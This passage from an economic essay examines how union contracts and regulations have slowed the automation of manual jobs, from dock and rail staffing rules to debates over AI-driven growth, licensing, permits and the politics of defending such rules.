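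In exchange, the employers protected the existing workforce. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. It says longshoremen of that time gained higher wages, job security and better pensions, and that union leaders had decided they could not resist new machines indefinitely. Dockers without full registration had a weaker claim, and a 1959 contract had already excluded them from a $1.5 million mechanisation fund.

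Once its members had this security, the union wanted the machines, because dockers with a guaranteed income had less to fear from forklifts than from heavier loads. By 1963, according to Air Freight News, it was complaining that the employers were raising output by working the men harder, and it demanded forklifts and other equipment. The employers resisted these demands.

Shipping containers then moved much of the packing away from the docks, and the union tried to keep that work for its members. *Wage Chronology* records a 1969 agreement under which union members were to pack and unpack containers at or near the docks, except those loaded by a factory.

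The current West Coast contract keeps the bargain of 1960 in a changed form. It accepts that robots will replace some equipment operators and other dockers, but reserves maintenance and repair of the machines for union members. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, the contract also guarantees a weekly income to eligible registered workers who can't find full-time work, including those who lose it to technology.

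### A limit that expires in 2030

Dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to another union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which has fought automation more directly. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, raising the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Fortune (2025) reports 45,000 dockers, while FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* says the contract covers 24,000 people who handle containers at 14 ports.

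The two sides agreed on automation in January 2025. The ports may introduce more technology than before, but they have to hire people when they do. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, with full automation defined in Supply Chain Dive's report as "devoid of human interaction". Almost 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

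The ban may protect fewer jobs than its wording suggests. A crane that moves by itself is arguably not devoid of human interaction if someone in an office is watching it and three other cranes. The duty to hire people along with new machines probably matters more, though its effect depends on how many people must be hired.

The pay rise will give employers a much stronger reason to seek an end to the automation ban in the 2030 negotiations. A machine that replaced a docker on the top rate for 2,000 hours a year would have saved $78,000 a year in wages under the old contract. At the end of the new one, it would save $126,000.

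### Are automated ports more productive?

The evidence that automation makes ports more productive is weak, though American ports say they are falling behind more automated rivals such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). A 2021 report by the International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa (2021). In a 2017 McKinsey survey, industry leaders thought automated ports were generally less productive. At some automated ports, the return on capital was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

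The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents dockers' unions, promotes a study by the research centre CENIT that found no evidence that full automation raises productivity. The federation has an interest in that result, but McKinsey, which does not, reached a similar one.

An automated terminal that moves no more containers per hour can still be worth building if it avoids strikes. The managers in McKinsey's survey also reported better safety, steadier performance and far fewer interruptions from things like shift changes. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* finds that early adopters had underestimated some of the benefits, including quicker turnaround for trucks and an end to stoppages over labour disputes. Their savings on wages were only slightly larger than they had expected.

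These findings cover few terminals, and the surveys are several years old. If they still hold, many port machines are so-so technologies that produce little saving to pass on to shippers, so limiting their use would cost shippers little.

Union contracts aren't the main reason people still work on the docks. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993. By 2021 only 53 terminals in the world had any automation, with about 4% of global capacity, and none had fully automated the cranes that load and unload ships. Most of the other 96% is outside the United States, where American dockers' contracts don't apply.

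### How the rules compare

The dates in the second column are approximate, because employers, unions and courts disagreed about when a job had become unnecessary.

| Job | When employers could manage without it | When the job went | Rule | Main sponsor | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireman on freight diesels | 1930s on some railways, mid-1950s generally | From 1964, with about 5,000 firemen's jobs left in 1985 | National agreement of 1937 | Firemen's union | Arbitration with severance pay, then attrition |
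| Third brakeman in Arkansas | Mid-1950s | After the repeal of 1972 | State laws of 1907 and 1913 | Trainmen's union, for such laws in general | Referendum that protected existing staff |
| Flight engineer | 1968, on the Boeing 737 | From 1981, as airlines replaced older jets | Union crew policy | Pilots' union | Presidential task force |
| Extra men in West Coast dock gangs | 1950s | From 1961 | Contract limits on gangs and loads | ILWU | Pay and pension guarantees |
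| East and Gulf Coast dockers | Not yet for a whole terminal | Still there | Contract until September 2030 | International Longshoremen's Association | None so far |
| Second person on a freight train | In dispute | Still there | Federal rule of 2024 and state laws | Rail unions | Case-by-case approval |

When a staffing rule ended, the new arrangement often protected the current workers but not their posts. The West Coast docks and the Arkansas referendum fit this pattern best. The railway firemen fit it only in part, because the 1963 award removed 18,000 posts quickly and gave some men money instead of work. Attrition later became the main way of cutting posts. Flight engineers gained time mostly because their aircraft stayed in service for many years.

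Such a deal suits both the employer and the union. If 9% of the workers leave each year, an employer that promises jobs to 1,000 people is paying only about 390 of them ten years later, whereas a rule that fixes the number of posts costs the same every year. The union's current members vote on the contract and keep their incomes, while people who would have taken the jobs later lose out and have no vote. The deal also requires the company buying the machines to employ the workers they replace, which a robotaxi company usually doesn't.

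These cases aren't representative of the jobs that machines could take. They are well documented because the unions could stop trains, flights or ships, so presidents appointed boards, which wrote long reports. Jobs that disappeared without a dispute left fewer records. Office cleaners and kitchen porters have no national agreement and can't stop the country's freight, so most manual workers could probably expect a similar rule to protect them for far less than the ten to thirty years that the firemen gained.

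## How strong and lasting the effect could be

The staffing rules on railways, aircraft and docks each covered a single industry. Several investors and researchers make a much broader claim, that regulation will hold back capable machines across most of the economy. Others think it will only delay them. Nearly all of them are arguing about economic growth rather than manual jobs, and the effects on each could be very different, since a rule might keep a million people in work while barely slowing growth, or slow growth without saving any jobs.

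### Sectors where prices keep rising

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2023 that AI is "already illegal across most of the economy", according to Fortune (2023). His evidence is a chart of price changes in about a dozen sectors. Products get cheaper and better where governments let technology lower prices, as with televisions. Prices climb in education, health care and housing, where he thinks regulation keeps technology out. *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen*, an essay on the blog Wood from Eden, quotes his resulting prediction that the regulated sectors will keep growing as a share of the economy until they make up 99% of it.

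Regulated products can take up a larger share of spending even if nothing changes in the regulated sectors. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on regulated products and the same on unregulated ones. If technology cuts the prices of unregulated products by 90% and people buy twice as many of them, spending on them falls to $20 billion. The regulated share of spending then rises from 50% to 83%.

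But the Baumol effect can produce the same shift without regulation. Andreessen's list of slow sectors includes eldercare, childcare and construction, which involve a lot of physical work that no machine could do while their prices were rising. The chart therefore can't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), names the obstacles sector by sector:

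- In housing, land-use policy drives costs in big cities.
- Solar farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of permits and lawsuits.
- In transport, the Biden administration opposed cutting cargo train crews by even one person.
- Clinical trials that once cost $10,000 per patient now cost $500,000, mostly because of what Dourado calls industry dysfunction.

Media has few such barriers, but it makes up only about 2% of world output, so even a huge change there would barely affect overall growth.

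Most of these obstacles limit what people may build, not which machines they may use. When a city refuses permission for a block of flats, bricklayers have less work and are no better protected from robots. Dourado's essay is therefore a good argument that growth will be slow but, apart from its example of train crews, a poor one that manual jobs will last. It also weakens the case that AI will raise demand for manual work, because cheaper architecture creates no building jobs if the buildings don't get planning permission.

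Dourado admits he was once wrong about online video, after watching a clip play at one frame a second in 1998. One commenter in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a forum thread about his essay, argues that excessive regulation matters when the economy grows by 2% or 3% a year but probably not at 20% or 30%. This would apply only once fast growth had begun. Someone replying in another thread, *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, suggests how it might begin. If the semiconductor industry grew by 30% a year, it alone could become the main driver of faster growth by about 2040.

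### Many small obstacles

*The Great Inflection* is a 2023 debate between Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an AI researcher, about what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work that people do. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate, or roughly 20% a year, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu initially gives this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%.

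Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are physical, such as the time crops take to grow, and others are legal. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission and environmental studies, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Clancy thinks legislators will eventually update these rules, but slowly, and doesn't claim that any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* gives an example of a bottleneck that matters more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress will be limited by how fast the American drug regulator approves them.

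Besiroglu replies that people can work around bottlenecks to some extent. The two-input formula used earlier for physical and intellectual work can be extended to many tasks. Suppose people must do a share f of all tasks, machines make the rest almost free, and everyone moves into the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − r)/r)

where r again sets how easily one input can replace another.

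| Share of tasks left to people | Rise in output if tasks cannot replace each other at all | Rise in output if r = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Clancy's example, in which machines take over half the tasks and progress doubles in speed, corresponds to the top of the middle column. Besiroglu's claim that output could rise by one or two orders of magnitude with 25% of tasks left to people fits the right-hand column better. The pace of automation matters as much as these totals. A 16-fold rise over a decade means growth of 32% a year, but the same rise over a century means less than 3% a year.

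Everyone still has a job in every row of the table. A law that reserved a quarter of all tasks for people could preserve full employment while the economy grew 16-fold, so Besiroglu could be right about growth and regulation could still protect many jobs. The calculation assumes that anyone can do the reserved tasks, but a licence that takes four years to earn would keep most displaced workers out.

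Clancy's best evidence is that American growth stayed near 2% a year even as machines took over much of the work of unloading ships, assembling products and calculating, and investors always had an incentive to automate the rest. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. By the end, Besiroglu suggests a 25% to 75% chance of explosive growth, and the two are closer to agreement than when they began.

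### Where mistakes are dangerous

Regulation plays a smaller part in the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics of rapid growth mentioned earlier. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reviews about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

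Self-driving cars show how the danger of real-world mistakes can slow the automation of manual work. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every loss within hours, but a car has to learn partly on real roads, where a mistake may kill a pedestrian. Developers could therefore expand testing only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation often enforces these limits, citing the approval of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. If they are right that the danger itself slows adoption, repealing the rules would speed it up less than Andreessen or Dourado would expect. In Texas, eight years passed between legal permission for driverless trucks and regular service, which supports their view. In a presentation with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that regulation can encourage adoption.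 A clear approval test might do so by reassuring insurers.

More recently, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined the profession where AI is most advanced. The comparison is useful because programmers generally need no licence, so something other than the kind of rule that protects train crews must be keeping them employed.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will follow the path of electricity or the internet. This is a fair criticism of the long-range forecast, but it applies less to the claim about dangerous work, which is based on how developers test such systems.

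### Robots that build robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that the effect would be strong. Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving, which employed Clancy when it was called Open Philanthropy. The argument starts from an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. It could also operate machinery, so factories could manufacture their own workers.

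To estimate how fast this economy would grow, Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If robots and chips replaced human labour and everything were reinvested, physical output would double about once a year. If only half were reinvested, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no one to staff the new factories.

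A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would also save its purchase price in wages in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The build-out would be slower at first because few such robots exist. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and factories might hire more people in the meantime, as in the period of AI-directed human labour described earlier.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow all this but thinks it can't stop it. Rules that keep people in jobs like babysitting don't matter to the calculation, because the growing part of the economy consists of mines, power plants, machine shops and building sites. But Dourado's permits apply to exactly those things. In a simplified version of the model, suppose every new plant has to wait T years for approval after its owner has paid for it. The growth rate g then satisfies

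g = 0.69 × e^(−gT)

where 0.69 is the growth rate that doubles output in a year. A wait of four years lengthens the doubling time to about 2.7 years, and a wait of ten years lengthens it to about 4.6. That is a large delay, but output would still grow far faster than it does now. The result is very different if an agency can approve only a fixed number of plants a year. Growth then can't compound at all until the agency expands or somebody changes the law.

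Binder's forecast is best read as an estimate of what could happen if capable, cheap robots existed, which is also the situation the argument about regulation is meant to cover. Binder judges that current AI systems are not close to doing every remote job, and the tables can't show whether a $30,000 robot could wire an old house.

### How much manual work the rules cover

Andreessen's phrase "most of the economy" can be checked against employment figures. The table lists job counts for eight large manual occupations in the United States. The counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) and *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). For three occupations, the exact counts come from Wagedex, which republishes the bureau's data, including in its *Occupation ranking*.

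| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 (millions) | Presence rule or prior approval? | Can the work move elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.31 | Only for machines that count as medical devices | No |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.85 | None specific to machines | Some food preparation can |
| Hand labourers and freight movers | 3.0 | Few, mainly dock contracts | Warehouse work can |
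| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 | None specific to machines | Online orders can |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.06 | Yes, in some states | Only if the route can change |
| Construction labourers | 1.1 | None specific to machines | Some, through prefabrication |
| Electricians | 0.76 | Often, through licences that only people can hold | Mostly no |
| Carpenters | 0.67 | None specific to machines | Some, through prefabrication |

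These occupations have about 18.5 million jobs. Truck drivers and electricians hold 15% of them, but rules don't protect all of those jobs now, because states such as Texas allow driverless trucks. Adding home aides raises the share to 38%, but a robot that washes dishes or fetches a blanket wouldn't normally need medical approval.

The count leaves out some workers such rules cover, including train crews and pilots. It also leaves out people employed directly by households and the self-employed, including many taxi drivers. Janitors are another large group missing from the table, and no general rule requires a person to accompany a cleaning robot.

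Hardly any rules stop a machine from doing an aide's or a labourer's work, even though eldercare and construction are both on Andreessen's list of slow, regulated sectors. A nursing home may need a licence, inspections and a minimum number of staff, and a builder may need a dozen permits. Apart from the staffing minimum, those rules apply whether people or robots do the work. For most manual workers, any protection that regulation gives would have to come from new rules, which legislators could still write, as the Minneapolis council tried to do for robotaxis.

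### Law, preference and cost

Manual jobs may also survive for reasons other than law, even after machines can do everything a person can. Customers may want a human being, as when parents refuse to leave a baby with a robot or a dying patient wants a hand to hold. In other jobs, such as restoring violins, the market is too small to justify a special machine. In still others, such as plumbing old buildings, the work varies so much that people stay cheaper than machines for a long time.

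These kinds of protection end in different ways. A legislature can repeal a staffing rule quickly, and the job may disappear as soon as employers can buy the machine. A preference for human workers usually weakens gradually and depends on price. A family might pay $5 an hour more for a human nanny but not $20 more. Work that survives because robots are expensive is safe only until robots get cheaper.

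In the jobs where trust matters most, such as policing or supervising a dangerous site, it is hard to tell whether regulation or distrust of machines keeps people employed. People may support a law requiring a human officer because they distrust machines, and the law then prevents anyone from finding out whether the distrust would last. New York's automatic lifts offer some guidance, since tenants' nervousness about them kept most operators in work for only about a decade.

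### Competition between places

Regulation is weakest where production can move. If one state required a person beside every baking robot, a bread company could build its factory across the border and truck the loaves back, and the state would lose the baking jobs. A haircut, a taxi ride or a bath for an elderly patient has to happen where the customer is, so a city can regulate it without losing the work to a neighbour. The Wood from Eden essay similarly argues, in discussing Andreessen's chart, that industrial production is global and that governments regulate local activities because they can.

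Binder's argument about competition is stronger for factories than for local services such as taxis. Binder expects that if one state forbids a build-out, it will move to a neighboring state, and that a country that refuses the robots will fall behind one that accepts them. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much. Because military strength depends on industry, that gap would put great pressure on any country to allow automated factories, but far less on a city council to allow driverless taxis. A country could therefore automate its factories and still require taxis to have human drivers.

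Some countries already do something like this nationwide. India requires a driver to control the vehicle everywhere in the country, so no Indian city can attract robotaxis by being more permissive. Repealing that requirement wouldn't be enough because, as Ravindran and colleagues point out, India has no separate law that assigns liability to software when nobody is driving. Legislators would have to write one.

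Businesses can move part of some local work to places where the rules don't apply. A builder can have wall panels made in another state and only assemble them on site. Strict rules on construction robots might therefore preserve less work for carpenters than the size of the trade suggests.

### The reward for getting rid of a rule

Besiroglu argues that AI's enormous economic value would create strong incentives to remove or evade restrictions. Whether this applies to a particular job depends on the kind of rule. In the earlier cost example, a worker costs $25 an hour and the law requires an attendant at $16 an hour on every machine. The company chooses the cheaper legal option, and the last column shows what it would save without the requirement.

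| Machine's cost per hour | Cheapest legal option | Saving per hour without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | Worker, $25 | $5 |
| $12 | Worker, $25 | $13 |
| $9 | Either, $25 | $16 |
| $2 | Machine with attendant, $18 | $16 |

The company's hourly reward for fighting the rule grows as the machine gets cheaper, but it can't exceed the attendant's pay, however good the machine becomes. The total reward can keep rising if cheaper rides attract more passengers. It can also rise if manual workers become scarce and the attendant's pay goes up, so rules protecting manual work are most expensive when that work is most valuable.

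Even a large reward for breaking a rule doesn't lead to much evasion if violations are easy to detect. From the 1780s, Britain tried to keep its lead in textiles by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. Besiroglu expects similar trouble with AI, because the cost of training a given system falls by about 60% a year. At that pace, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after ten years, and governments could hardly monitor everyone able to afford it. But police can easily spot a taxi without a driver. Evasion is a more serious threat to rules about software, or about robots inside private warehouses and homes.

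### Who would defend the rules

Andreessen describes regulation as a hidden basic income for people who work in protected sectors, and predicts that virtually everyone will eventually work in one. If so, the rules would become harder to repeal as automation spread, because a growing majority of voters would depend on them. Besiroglu expects the reverse, because people whose labour has lost its value can't threaten to withhold it, and the owners of AI could end up shaping the law. Binder adds that governments would no longer need citizens as taxpayers or soldiers and so could ignore them, much as rulers with oil revenue can.

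The oil states are a less clear example than Binder suggests. Kuwait employs most of its working citizens in the public sector, so a government that doesn't need its people's labour may still pay them to have jobs. Clancy objects that such predictions assume very powerful AI and then add a theory of politics. If AI turns out to be less powerful than that, workers keep their bargaining power.

Home aides would find it harder than dockers to defend a rule, because dockers can close a port, while aides work separately in other people's homes. The aides' growing numbers are an advantage, though. Government forecasts in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) imply that they will account for about one in seven of the jobs the country adds by 2035. But clients may not support the aides if a robot would let clients afford more hours of help.

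A presence rule preserves its own supporters as long as it keeps the number of posts constant. Under attrition, the union has fewer members each year to defend the remaining posts. Companies are unreliable allies. Uber, for example, would have little reason to keep backing human drivers if it owned a robotaxi fleet. Companies that have already paid for a permit benefit when newcomers have to pay too, so approval requirements may gain defenders as jobs disappear, though these companies want to keep the permit system rather than the drivers.

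Rules can also last because nobody pays attention to them. The Wood from Eden essay, written by a couple building their own house in Sweden, complains of a 2009 requirement for safety glass in large windows, which doubled the price. It argues that such rules outlive the public concern that produced them unless they become annoying enough to be a political issue. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol fits this description better than a requirement for a monitor in every taxi would.

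### Disagreements about facts and about time

Researchers could investigate some of these disputes now. Andreessen attributes high prices to regulation, but Baumol's effect would produce them even without it. Comparing similar places with different rules could separate the two causes. Narayanan and Kapoor think danger would slow adoption even without regulators, and the spread of driverless trucks in permissive states will test this. Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how many tasks will stay with people and how easily cheap machine work can substitute for those tasks. Past data are less useful here because no earlier machine could do most kinds of work.

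Other disputes are largely about which time span matters. Tawil groups forecasters partly by how soon they expect change. The group he calls alarmed expects AI to replace a large part of office work over roughly the next decade, while the patient group expects change to take several decades. Clancy doesn't deny that legislators will update their rules. Binder doesn't deny that rules will slow the robots, but calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Those years would matter a great deal to a driver close to retirement.
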